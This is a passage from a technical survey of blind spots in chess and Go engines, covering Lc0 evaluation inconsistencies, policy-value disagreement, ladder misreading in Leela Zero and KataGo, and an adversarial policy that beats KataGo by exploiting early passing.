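The way Lc0's search averages values partly explains the many small gaps after recommended moves. Fluri and colleagues take the value of a position to be the value of its best move. Lc0's search calculates that value by averaging every simulation that went through the move, including those in which the opponent replied badly. Suppose 80% of the simulations follow the opponent's best reply, which gives the player a value of 0.2, and the rest follow weaker replies, which give the player 0.5. The average is 0.26. After the player makes the move, the value depends only on the best reply and drops to 0.2, a gap of 0.06 even though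 the network evaluated every position correctly. Averaging can't produce gaps of 0.5 so easily, which is a good reason to concentrate on the right-hand side of the table.

### A recommended move that allows mate

One of the large gaps comes from a master-level game. Lc0, with Black to move, gives Black a 68% chance of winning and recommends Re8, a rook move to the back rank. After the move, it puts Black's chances at 0%, because Re8 lets White force checkmate.

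These percentages are chances of winning, which Lc0 computes from the value q and the probability of a draw d:

chance of winning = (q + 1 − d) / 2

If Black has a 68% chance of winning, q is 0.36 + d, where d is the probability of a draw. Since d can be at most 0.32, Black's value before the move was between 0.36 and 0.68. If White's mate is certain, Black's value after the move is -1, a drop of at least 1.36 on a scale from -1 to 1.

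Fluri and colleagues don't trace how the search missed the mate, but the selection formula suggests one possible explanation. Before Black moves, the 400 simulations are split between Re8 and Black's other moves. After Re8, all 400 go to White's replies. In the earlier example of a neglected move, a move with a prior of 1% got its first simulation at around 400. If Re8 had received 250 simulations, the search would not have tried a mating reply with that prior, but a new search starting after Re8 would just have reached it. This explanation also fits the lower failure rate for forced moves, since there are no alternatives to take up simulations.

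A recommended-move failure is therefore often a sign that the search stopped too early. Lc0 can find the problem one move later, but by then it has played the losing move. If the value instead rises after the move, Lc0 underestimated its own position and may have lost nothing.

### From one simulation to 3,200

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. The numbers are again percentages of positions.

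| Simulations | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 31.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 800 | 12.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 1,600 | 10.5 | 0.06 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| 3,200 | 6.5 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0 |

Most of the large gaps disappear within the first 100 simulations. With a single simulation, 3.2% of the positions have a gap above 0.5, which would be about 12,800 in a sample of 400,000. With 100 simulations, the number falls to about 280.

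After that, failures fall more slowly. Going from 400 simulations to 3,200 multiplies the search by eight but cuts failures by a factor of only 3 at the lowest threshold and about 6.6 at 0.25. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of the search removes a roughly constant share of the remaining failures. That share works out to about 30% at the lowest threshold and a little under half at 0.25.

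Large gaps become very rare with more search. At 1,600 simulations and above, no recommended move changed the value by more than 0.75. Search did better here than in Go, where two added stones still caused blunders in most games at 50 simulations. However, Lan and colleagues searched for the worst case in each Go game, whereas these percentages describe an ordinary sample.

### Searching for worse positions

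Fluri and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures, using a genetic algorithm on pawnless boards. They started with 1,000 random positions and measured how much Lc0's evaluation changed when they rotated each board by 180 degrees. The algorithm kept positions with large differences, combined them by exchanging pieces between boards, and made small random changes, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square. After at most 20 rounds, it started again with new positions, until it had examined 50,000 positions.

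At 1,600 simulations, random sampling found gaps above 0.5 in 0.05% of the boards, or about 25 out of 50,000. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%, or 100 to 250 boards. For gaps above 0.75, the rate rose from 0.01% with random sampling to between 0.08% and 0.2% with the genetic algorithm. Fluri and colleagues describe the improvement as up to ninefold, which matches their first run, but their figures for the second run give an increase of about twentyfold. The second run also found a gap above 1, larger than any in the random sample.

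The genetic algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling, about 9% against 15% above 0.05, perhaps because it tested only one of the seven transformations. Its totals may also greatly overstate the number of distinct weaknesses, since boards descended from the same parent can share the arrangement that confuses the network. Still, the algorithm shows that much worse errors exist than those found in a random sample, even with four times the search of the main experiment.

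### Why colour mirroring fails least

Lc0's low failure rate on colour mirroring is weak evidence of what its network has learned, because the program does most of the mirroring itself. According to a reply in *Input planes for neural network* (2020), a thread in the Lc0 discussion group, the networks always receive the board from White's side, and the program switches the sides when Black is to move. Code in lczerolens, a library for studying Lc0's networks, likewise flips the board when Black is to move, and encodes each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

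A white knight on f3 with White to move and a black knight on f6 with Black to move enter the network as the same input, so the network doesn't have to learn that the colours are equivalent. Rotations and left-right reflections are not converted to a shared input in this way, and their failure rates are much higher. At a threshold of 0.1, board transformations fail 87 times as often as colour mirroring.

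Part of this difference comes from the design of the tests. The board transformation test compares eight versions of a position, which form 28 pairs, while the colour mirroring test compares one pair. If every pair were equally likely to fail, the extra pairs could multiply the failure rate by at most 28. The rest of the difference must come from something else, such as the encoding or the unusual boards.

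The encoding can't account for every result. Lc0's evaluations of a position and its mirror image differed by more than 0.05 in about 1,600 of 400,000 cases, and by more than 0.25 in about 40. Every difference would be zero if mirrored positions gave the network identical inputs and the search were completely deterministic. Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes Lc0's internal board as colour-agnostic except for a flag that records whether the colours have been flipped. If this flag reaches the network, mirrored positions have inputs that differ only in the flag, which could explain some of the differences. Fluri and colleagues consider the slight remaining randomness in the graphics processor negligible, and they don't investigate what caused the 40 larger differences.

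### Stockfish with two kinds of evaluation

To see whether another design has the same problem, Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1, which can evaluate positions with either its neural network or the older hand-written formula. They adjusted how many positions each version searched until it scored about evenly against Lc0 at 400 simulations. This took about 81,000 positions with the neural network and about 4.1 million with the formula. They also ran the formula with 81,000 positions to separate the effect of the evaluation from that of the search.

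In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of gaps above 0.05 and the second is the percentage above 0.5.

| Check | Neural network, 81,000 | Formula, 4.1 million | Formula, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 25.6 / 1.1 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 23.2 / 1.2 |
| Colour mirroring | 25.0 / 0.9 | 16.4 / 0.2 | 25.8 / 1.0 |
| Forced moves | 11.1 / 0.8 | 15.6 / 0.4 | 25.0 / 1.9 |
| Board transformations | 7.5 / 1.8 | 3.7 / 0.4 | 25.9 / 6.9 |

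Most of these rates are higher than Lc0's, but that doesn't prove Stockfish is less consistent. Stockfish measures advantages in hundredths of a pawn, and Fluri and colleagues had to convert these scores into probabilities and then into Lc0's scale. Lc0 gives a value of 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's converted score reaches 1 as soon as a win is likely enough. This can make the same disagreement look larger for Stockfish. If one version of a position looks level and the other looks very good, Lc0 might give 0 and 0.85 while Stockfish gives 0 and 1.

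Comparisons within one engine avoid most of this problem, and colour mirroring gives the clearest contrast. Counting only differences above 0.05, the mirroring check fails about as often as the recommended-move check in Stockfish, but only about one-fiftieth as often in Lc0. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), Stockfish's network also scores the position for the player about to move, so the contrast can't simply come from a fixed view of White and Black.

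The search is a more likely cause. Alpha-beta search cuts off branches according to what it has already found, so the order in which it tries moves affects which branches it cuts. If mirroring changes that order, the engine spends its 81,000 positions on different lines and may stop with a different answer. Fluri and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their results with the formula support it. When the engine searched 81,000 positions, 1.0% of mirrored pairs differed by more than 0.5, but only 0.2% did with about fifty times as much search.

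Fluri and colleagues take the comparison as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation. That fits three of the checks, where the neural network's and the formula's rates of large gaps are similar or differ by a factor of about two when both search 81,000 positions. But on the board transformations, the formula produces gaps above 0.5 nearly four times as often as the network, so the quality of the evaluation clearly matters too on unusual boards.

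Two other studies of Stockfish, which Hu and colleagues summarise, suggest that search depth matters. Méndez and colleagues applied symmetries and colour swaps to more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation they tested. Martin and colleagues reproduced these results at the original search depth of ten single moves, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. They also report that for each position there is a depth beyond which the differences disappear. This is compatible with the slow improvement in Lc0, since the amount of search needed may vary so widely between positions that some still fail at any given setting.

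### Random boards and real games

The 180 large failures on pawnless boards come from positions that almost never occur in games, which are what Lc0's network learns from. With four pieces a side placed on random squares, a piece is often undefended or a king exposed, so the result may depend on a single capture or check.

The training also does little to make the network evaluate rotated boards alike. AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and reflected copies of its positions. Silver and colleagues dropped this for AlphaZero because the rules of chess don't have those symmetries in general. Lithander, the developer of another chess engine, notes in *Devlog of Leorik* that a network of the type Stockfish uses can't represent even the near-symmetry between left and right unless the programmer builds it in.

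The board transformations are therefore good evidence that Lc0's network generalises imperfectly, but poor evidence of how often Lc0 errs in a game. They also do not show which of the contradictory values is wrong. Tablebases can settle such questions only for endgames with seven or fewer pieces, and these boards have eight.

The recommended-move check is more useful for estimating practical risk because its positions come from real games. At 400 simulations, a gap above 0.5 occurred in about one position in 3,300. If Lc0 made 25 middlegame decisions per game at that setting, in positions like those in the sample, a gap of this size would appear in roughly one game in 130. At 3,200 simulations, it would appear in fewer than one game in 400. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because some of the gaps would be harmless and human games may contain positions that Lc0 would avoid.

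The failures also haven't yet been described precisely enough to count as a blind spot. Pawnless boards are a large class, Lc0 is right about nearly all of them, and Fluri and colleagues don't identify a pattern that predicts which ones will fail. An opponent therefore could not plan a game around these errors, as players can with the cyclic exploit. The checks are still practical for someone who uses Lc0 for analysis, since evaluating a position again after the recommended move takes only one more search.

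### When the policy and the value disagree

The same network's outputs can also conflict within a single position, when its policy favours a winning move but its value predicts a loss. Grupen's Cornell doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), studies this in small games where exact results are available. Grupen attributes the conflict to AlphaZero's training objective, which has separate terms for the value and the policy and does not require them to agree. During play, the search can hide the problem by correcting both outputs.

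Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check every legal position. Grupen's AlphaZero soon learned to play it perfectly with search, but did much worse when it chose moves directly from the policy. Its values were also wrong in many positions, especially ones it had rarely or never visited in training. Some values had a squared error above 3.5 on the scale from -1 to 1, which means the network rated a won position as an almost certain loss, or the reverse.

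To measure disagreement, Grupen turns the values into a second policy. The network evaluates the position after each legal move a, and the move receives the probability

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / (sum of e^v(b) over all legal moves b)

where v(a) is the value after the move. The disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of this policy from the one that the search produces, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It is zero when they are identical.

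This measure can show disagreement even when policy and value agree completely. Suppose a player has five moves, one of which wins and four of which lose. A perfect value function gives the winning move 1 and each losing move -1, and the formula turns these values into a probability of only 65% for the winning move. If the search policy is certain of that move, as it should be, the divergence is -ln(0.65), or about 0.43. This may help explain why, in the thesis, a version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions had even higher measured disagreement in tic-tac-toe than the ordinary version, although almost none of its values were badly wrong. Grupen attributes this result to real inconsistency between policy and value.

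The remedy changes training in two ways. The program sometimes picks its move from the value-based policy instead of the search, so both outputs have to support good play. It also generates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies of each position and adds to the training data the copy whose value differs most from the original's. This second change uses a check like those of Fluri and colleagues to find training examples.

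In tic-tac-toe, the two changes together halved the measured disagreement. The share of positions with a squared error above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%, and the average error on unfamiliar positions fell from 1.44 to 0.64. The policy without search also played considerably better, though still not perfectly.

To find weak positions in the larger games, Grupen made AlphaZero play the move its search ranked lowest, over 100,000 games against itself. This led to endgames that normal training had probably missed. The table shows averages for positions where AlphaZero's value had a squared error above 1.

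| Game | Positions found | Squared error, before / after | Disagreement, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 / 1.20 | 1.41 / 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 / 1.29 | 0.98 / 0.43 |

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Grupen chose positions that AlphaZero had misjudged. Another network, even one trained the same way, would probably get some of them right. For 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe, three separately trained networks all had to misjudge a position for it to be included, which makes accidental errors less likely. But a fourth ordinary network that was not used to select the positions would have been a fairer comparison. Even after the remedy, the average squared error was above 1, the threshold for counting a position as badly evaluated.

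The tests were also small. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same work, reports 25 simulations per move for both versions of tic-tac-toe and 50 for Connect Four, with networks of only two to four residual blocks. Grupen and colleagues suggest that policy-value disagreement and inconsistent values lie behind the known failures of Go engines, but ran no experiments on Go or chess. Colour-swapped copies would add little to Lc0's training, since its input already converts one colour to the other. Rotated copies would be valid only for positions without pawns or castling rights. Grupen acknowledges that finding such weaknesses in large games will require new methods, and that removing policy-value disagreement might also remove some of the surprising strong moves that self-play produces.

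## Why do Go networks misread ladders?

Players can say which ladder positions engines tend to misread, whereas nobody has described a pattern in the contradictions that Fluri and colleagues found in Lc0. A ladder is a forced chase that can run from one corner of the board to the other, and a single stone near the far end can decide who wins it. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but engines that learn only from self-play pick them up late and unevenly, and some engines that beat professionals still got them wrong.

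### A chase across the board

A group with one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. Suppose Black has a single stone at D4, near the lower left corner, and White has stones at C4, C5 and D3. White starts the ladder by playing E4, which leaves the black stone with one liberty, at D5.

Black extends to D5 and has two liberties, D6 and E5. White plays D6, so Black extends to E5 and gains liberties at F5 and E6. White plays F5, Black extends to E6, and the pattern repeats, with the black stones forming a staircase towards the upper right corner. Each diagonal step takes four moves, two by each player, so the twelve steps from D4 to Q16 take 48 moves.

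If nothing is in the way, the chase ends at the edge of the board. Black's last move gains no second liberty there, and White captures the whole staircase of 30 stones.

Now suppose Black had a stone at Q16 before the ladder started. When the staircase reaches P16, it connects to that stone and has three liberties, so White can no longer put it in atari. White's chasing stones are also exposed to double atari. For example, Black can play F4, which puts E4 and F5 in atari at once, and White can save only one. The stone at Q16 is called a ladder breaker. If it were white, the ladder would work and Black would lose the whole staircase. The stones around D4, where the ladder starts, are the same in both cases, so they don't show who will win it.

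A stone can affect a ladder without being exactly on its path. In MikeKyle's 2018 forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn wrote that people don't read out most ladders and instead use a "rule of six", under which only stones in a diagonal band six lines wide matter. A 4-dan amateur replied that he reads his ladders out and wasn't sure what the rule was.

### How far a search can read

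An engine could find the result by playing the ladder out in its search, since every move is forced. The difficulty is the length. Wu notes that when all moves have the same average value, the search divides its simulations roughly in proportion to the priors. If the network gives each correct ladder move a prior of 90%, about 90% of the simulations stay in the ladder at each step. The share that reaches the end of a 48-move ladder is then

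0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0064

or about 10 of 1,600 simulations. If the prior is 80%, the share falls to 0.00002, and a search of 1,600 simulations will almost certainly never reach the end. Facebook AI (2019) gave this explanation in a post about ELF OpenGo: each correct move may be very likely, but the whole sequence isn't.

The same arithmetic shows why more search helps so little. With N simulations and a prior of p for each move, the search reads to a depth of about

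d = ln N / −ln p

With a prior of 80% on each move, 1,600 simulations reach a depth of about 33 moves and 6,400 reach about 39. Quadrupling the simulations adds six moves, or one and a half steps of the ladder.

A real search differs from this model because it directs more simulations to lines with better values. That helps if the network recognises the result before the ladder ends, but its value estimate can stay wrong until very late. xela's *How LZ reads out ladders* describes an early Leela Zero network that gave Black a 69% chance of winning near the end of a ladder that White was about to complete. After White's next move, the network gave White 100%. A search that stopped before that move would have passed the wrong value back up the tree.

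The engine also has to judge ladders that haven't started yet. If a ladder would begin ten moves into a variation, only a fraction of the simulations reach its first move, and the ladder needs dozens more. According to Bill Spight in MikeKyle's thread, human players have an advantage here because their memory is so limited that they mostly follow one line at a time, which is how to read a ladder.

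### The range of a convolutional network

The network could avoid the problem by recognising a ladder's result immediately. Many players have assumed it can't, because a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a thread from the project's early months, members discussed a game in which the engine played a "ladder breaker" that didn't break the ladder. One member thought the network's range was too short. The ladder was about eight points long, which the shallow network could just cover, but the breaker's consequences probably extended further.

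The explanation fits very small networks. A layer of 3-by-3 filters carries information one point in any direction, including diagonally, and each block of these networks contains two such layers. Five blocks therefore carry it about ten points, too few to reach from D4 to the breaker at Q16, which is twelve points away both horizontally and vertically. Six blocks are enough for that ladder. Twenty blocks, the size of ELF OpenGo's network, have a range of 40 points on a board only 18 steps across.

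A deep network also has enough capacity to compute a ladder's outcome. One filter could copy a signal from the next point along the diagonal. The signal would be "broken" if that point holds a black stone, "works" if it holds a white stone, and whatever arrives from further away if it is empty. Twelve such layers would settle the ladder from D4 to Q16. Breakers beside the path would need a few more filters of the same kind.

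But training has to find this arrangement through small adjustments, and a relay that carries the signal only halfway gives no information about a stone at the far end. In the ladder thread, the forum member moha argued that several layers have to jointly compute intermediate facts, such as which stone comes first along a diagonal, and that this is close to the limit of what training can discover. Distant stones also start with less influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that only a fraction of the area a unit could theoretically draw on has a real effect on its output, and that this effect falls off from the centre in a bell curve.

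Some layers in KataGo's network compute the average and maximum of a signal over the whole board and feed them back to every point, so that distant information reaches each point directly. Wu introduced this because convolution alone makes global information hard or impossible to use, and removing it increased the training needed to reach a given strength by a factor of 1.6. But an average or maximum doesn't record where a stone is, and a ladder's outcome depends on that location.

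### What ELF OpenGo learned

DeepMind encountered the problem first. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training than other basic concepts, although ladders are among the first things human players learn.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook measured this late learning in *ELF OpenGo*. They collected 100 games with ladders from a server where an early version of their engine played against other programs. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections, which gave 800 positions. They counted how often the network misplayed the ladder at different points in its training.

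Training ran for 1.5 million steps. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the network's weights, started at 0.01 and dropped to a tenth of its previous value after 500,000 steps and again after a million. The network generally got better at ladders while the rate stayed constant, but after each cut it got worse before recovering. Tian and colleagues don't explain why. The number of mistakes fluctuated throughout, and the network was still making some late in training. Searching with 6,400 simulations instead of 1,600 generally reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

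The positions came from games chosen because they contained difficult ladders, so the mistake rate is weak evidence of how often ELF OpenGo would misread an ordinary one. The weakness also appeared in serious games. The early version, using about 80,000 simulations a move, won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 players, but in some of them its estimate of its own position suddenly dropped. Tian and colleagues name ladders as one of the weaknesses behind such drops. The professionals gained an advantage but couldn't keep it.

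*Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, written by other programmers, says that ELF is superhuman but, like Leela Zero and similar programs, sometimes loses a game by playing a ladder that doesn't work. The retrained version probably read ladders better. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a forum member tried both versions on a position from a professional game. The old version favored running from a working ladder, while the new one briefly preferred that move but rejected it after a few thousand simulations.

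Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks have no natural way to represent a ladder, so they memorise particular situations instead. Facebook AI adds that the network probably has to learn each extra length of ladder separately. Neither publication tests these ideas, and counting a network's mistakes can't show whether it has memorised many ladders or learned an unreliable general method.

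### Why self-play teaches ladders badly

Leela Zero also had trouble with ladders in early 2018. A player in *Leela Zero Stuck* linked to a game on an online Go server in which a human had exploited this weakness. The engine was then only about as strong as a 1-dan amateur, so the game is a poor example of a superhuman engine failing, but it led to a useful argument about the cause.

Bill Spight suggested that two players with the same weakness can't easily teach each other to overcome it. If neither copy of the network can read a ladder, neither exploits the other's mistakes in one. Another member, kwhyte, expected the network to learn first to treat all unclear ladders as working, because running from a ladder that works loses more than chasing in one that fails. In a working ladder, the defender's group grows with every move before the whole group is captured.

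Even an engine that reads ladders well produces few useful examples, because the defender gives up the stone and plays elsewhere if the ladder works, and the attacker never starts it if it doesn't. The 48 moves are rarely played out, and usually only because somebody made a mistake. xela found a possible trace of this in several Leela Zero networks, which gave a low prior to the first move of a hopeless escape but often made continuing their first choice once that move was on the board. As xela points out, strong engines seldom run from a ladder that works, so in their games a player who has started running is usually right to continue.

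In MikeKyle's thread, moha lists several ways a network could cope with ladders without reading them. It could treat them as dangerous and avoid them, which is how players described ELF. It could also give every ladder move a high prior and let the search find out which ones work, which is how players described Leela Zero. The second approach is safe only for ladders that start at or near the current position, because deeper ones get too few simulations. According to moha, Leela Zero's preference swung back and forth for a time, perhaps depending on whether the latest network had encountered more ladders that worked or more that failed.

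### Seven Leela Zero networks

The forum comparison by xela, a 3-dan amateur, shows how these habits changed as the project moved to larger networks. It covers seven networks, numbered in the order the project produced them, with 2,000 simulations per position. The two positions have the same stones in the lower left corner, and White can start a ladder at G4 in both. In one, the ladder works and G4 is the only good move. In the other, black stones in the upper right break the ladder, so G4 is a mistake. The last two columns refer to the broken ladder.

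| Network | Blocks | Prior for G4, ladder works | Prior for G4, ladder broken | Simulations on G4 | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

Networks up to 173 give G4 almost the same prior whether or not the ladder works. Their policies respond to the start of a ladder but apparently not to the stone that decides whether it works. Only the 40-block network distinguishes the two positions without search.

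Networks 116, 157 and 173 all choose the losing move. Network 45, the oldest and one of the smallest, avoids it by playing C3, but it also plays C3 when the ladder works and C3 is wrong, so its correct choice is little evidence that it can read ladders. Even with a million simulations in the working ladder, it still chose C3, which received 967,909 of them, while G4 received only 13,831. When it had to defend against that ladder, it spent 1,977 of its 2,000 simulations on a hopeless escape.

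Networks 57 and 91 make a better comparison because they get both positions right, and they do so by search. Network 57 needs a little over 500 simulations to read the broken ladder through and find that C3 is better than G4. The next three networks in the table are larger and stronger, but they fail because they stop reading too soon. After White's G4, network 116 gives Black's escape a prior of 6%, behind two moves in other corners, and the search tries it only 34 times. The search follows the ladder part of the way across the board and stops while the network's value is still 79% in White's favour. The same network gave the escape a prior of 19% in the position where running was hopeless.

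The engine therefore got worse at this task for a while as it grew stronger. The small networks had vague priors and searched widely enough to find the breaker. The medium ones had learned to discard moves that usually fail, but not the exception. All three had more than enough range to reach the breaker, which is good evidence against the simple version of the range explanation.

It is hard to tell from only two board positions how well the 40-block network reads ladders in general. It might have learned to compute the result, or just that black stones in the upper right are bad for a ladder heading there. Another member, Uberdude, proposed moving the ladder breaker left one point at a time to see whether the network could detect when the breaker stopped working. Players' reports suggest that large networks weren't completely reliable. A contributor to *Leela Zero progress thread* writes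 that ladders sometimes "still ruin the day", even for 40-block networks.

Dave Sigaty, another player, found such a case with network 266, which is newer than any in the table. He started from the working ladder and had Black answer G4 with a strong ladder breaker in the upper right. White now has to deal with the ladder, but network 266's top choice through 1.3 million simulations was a local reply that didn't repair it. Only three of those simulations tried Black's escape after the reply. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, White's estimated chance of winning fell within 2,000 simulations. The engine could evaluate the escape but almost never searched it, which makes this the most extreme form of the neglected move described in the first section.

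### Inside the 40-block network

Researchers have since examined how Leela Zero's 40-block network tells a broken ladder from a working one. They built 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder and the attacker to move. The two boards in a pair differed by one stone, a breaker somewhere along the path. Without search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% on the boards with no breaker and 3.4% on those with one. (These are averages of the logarithms, converted back to probabilities.)

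To find the parts of the network responsible, they used a method called activation patching. The network runs on the board without a breaker, but at a chosen place inside it the researchers replace the numbers it has computed with those from the board that has one. If the probability of the ladder move doesn't change, that place carries no information about the breaker. If it falls all the way to the level of the broken ladder, that place carries everything. The score is

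(log p_patched − log p_works) / (log p_broken − log p_works)

where p is the probability of the ladder move. The score is 0% if the patch has no effect and 100% if it accounts for the whole difference.

Each of the 40 blocks produces 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 grid of numbers, one per point of the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five blocks, a total of 1,805 numbers, gave a score of 79.9%, which is enough to lower a probability of 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel scored 15.7%.

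In one example, information from the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the place where the attacker must move, and channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by about that depth. The network works out whether the ladder succeeds almost as soon as its layers can connect the two places, which leaves about 35 blocks to use the result.

How the network computes the answer is much less clear. The researchers identified 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to the signal in channel 118, but together these reproduced only about 40% of its effect. The channel also doesn't detect ladders. When the researchers moved a stone to remove the ladder, channel 118 stayed nearly the same, while the policy changed completely. The channel seems to respond to a stone along a diagonal, and other parts of the network determine whether that stone matters.

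Channel 118 also works in only one direction, from upper right to lower left. Ladders in the other directions appear to have their own channels, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere on the board but isn't built to treat rotated patterns alike. The researchers used only two starting lengths, after finding that the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. They attribute the poor accuracy on long ladders to their rarity in real games.

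These results support part of what Tian and colleagues suspected. The network learns each direction separately and does badly at unfamiliar lengths, so it hasn't learned ladders the way a beginner does. But one of its channels responds to breakers at different places on 50 pairs of boards, which takes more than memorising positions. The study covers only simple one-stone breakers and the policy without search, so it doesn't explain the mistakes Leela Zero made in games.

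### KataGo's ladder inputs

An easier way to handle ladders is to have ordinary code read them and give the network the result, as the original AlphaGo did. In MikeKyle's thread, a member named dfan explains that DeepMind removed the ladder inputs from AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could reach the top without hand-made features, and that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did the same because they were reproducing DeepMind's work. That choice partly caused their ladder problem.

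KataGo restored the ladder inputs. Its network receives 18 grids of yes-or-no information about the board, four of which concern ladders. One marks the stones that a ladder can capture now, and two more mark those it could capture one and two turns ago. The fourth marks the moves that would catch an opposing group in a ladder. Wu defines a ladder as a capture through an unbroken series of ataris that the defender can't escape. Code can check for one with little computation, because each player has only a move or two worth trying at each step.

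The engine computes these inputs for every position it evaluates, including positions deep in the search. When a simulation reaches the first move of a ladder ten moves into a variation, the network therefore receives the ladder's result as an input, and the engine no longer needs to search 48 further moves to find it.

A member of the forum thread had doubted that this would be worthwhile, since the program would have to check every atari in the search. In Wu's experiments, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength without its Go-specific inputs and two small rules for ending games sooner. That figure also reflects the loss of other features, including liberty counts and areas that are certain to survive, so the contribution of the ladder inputs is unknown. Wu also measured training by the number and size of network evaluations, which leaves out the time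 the ladder code takes.

Wang and colleagues list the ladder inputs among KataGo's improvements and write that these protect it from some weaknesses known from earlier Go networks. Sigaty's position is a small demonstration. After Black's ladder breaker, a 15-block KataGo network handled it in 252 simulations, whereas Leela Zero's 40-block network had failed with 1.3 million. The ladder inputs are the most obvious explanation for the difference, which clearly didn't come from network size.

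### A breaker that the inputs miss

The forum post *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, December 2021) shows a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time chose a losing move that depended on a ladder that didn't work, and it still recommended the move after more than 500,000 simulations. Sunshower had first seen the position about six months earlier and had waited to see whether further training would correct the error, but it didn't. The last KataGo network from before volunteers took over the training read the same ladder correctly.

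The reply evidently came from Wu, since the writer offered to see whether the position would be useful for training KataGo. The writer explained that the engine misreads a ladder breaker tactic deep in the variation, and called this "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading". That is fair under the definition used here, because one position doesn't establish a recurring type of error. Nor would just any amateur notice this one, since the first person to answer sunshower couldn't find the ladder.

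The diagnosis also suggests a limit to the inputs, which encode only whether a continuous series of ataris captures a group on the current board. They don't cover the case where the defender first plays a threat elsewhere that the attacker has to answer and that leaves a stone in the ladder's path. The policy and search still have to find that move, and if its prior is very low, the old problem returns. Wu's short reply doesn't describe the tactic, so it may have been a different kind.

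Sunshower asked whether continued training might introduce new blind spots. The worry is reasonable, since the Leela Zero comparison and the ELF OpenGo test both show that a network can get worse at ladders while it improves overall. However, this one case can't show how often that happens to KataGo.

Different network designs may also help. In one experiment, adding transformer layers to a convolutional Go network raised its accuracy at recognising ladders in human games from 59% to 80%. This fits the idea that direct links between distant points on the board make ladders easier to learn.

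Apparently no one has systematically tested KataGo's current networks on ladders. Facebook (2018) still offers just over 100 ladder positions with ELF OpenGo's code, but KataGo's inputs would already contain the answer to most plain ladders. A more demanding test would use ladders that the defender can break only by first making a threat elsewhere.

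## What other blind spots have been found in Go engines?

KataGo's ladder inputs correct only one kind of misreading, and researchers and Go programmers have found at least four other recurring errors in Go engines. Engines have ended games too soon, revived a dead group by giving away stones, misplayed one complicated opening, and miscounted the liberties of large groups. Changes to the code, more search, or training on chosen positions have removed or reduced all four.

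### Passing too early

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using 0.3% as many training steps as KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 999 of 1,000 games. The adversary takes a small corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and it wins on points.

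This works because the Tromp-Taylor rules leave dead stones on the board for scoring. Players get a point for an empty intersection only if every path from it through other empty points leads to their colour. If Black surrounds 100 connected empty points, a single white stone among them cancels all 100, because some paths now lead to White. Wang and colleagues used a milder version that first removes enemy stones from any area that Benson's algorithm can prove safe. KataGo hadn't secured its area well enough for the algorithm to prove it safe, so the adversary's stones stayed on the board.

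In another 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. It won the other three, in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and on average predicted a win by about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's network predicted the final score with a typical error of about two points, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because its self-play games looked nothing like these.

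KataGo lost far less often as it searched more. With 32 simulations, it lost 80% of games to an adversary that modeled it as playing without search, and more than 99% to a version that reproduced KataGo's search within its own. With 64 simulations, roughly enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost about half its games. With 128, it lost fewer than 10%.

### The dispute over scoring

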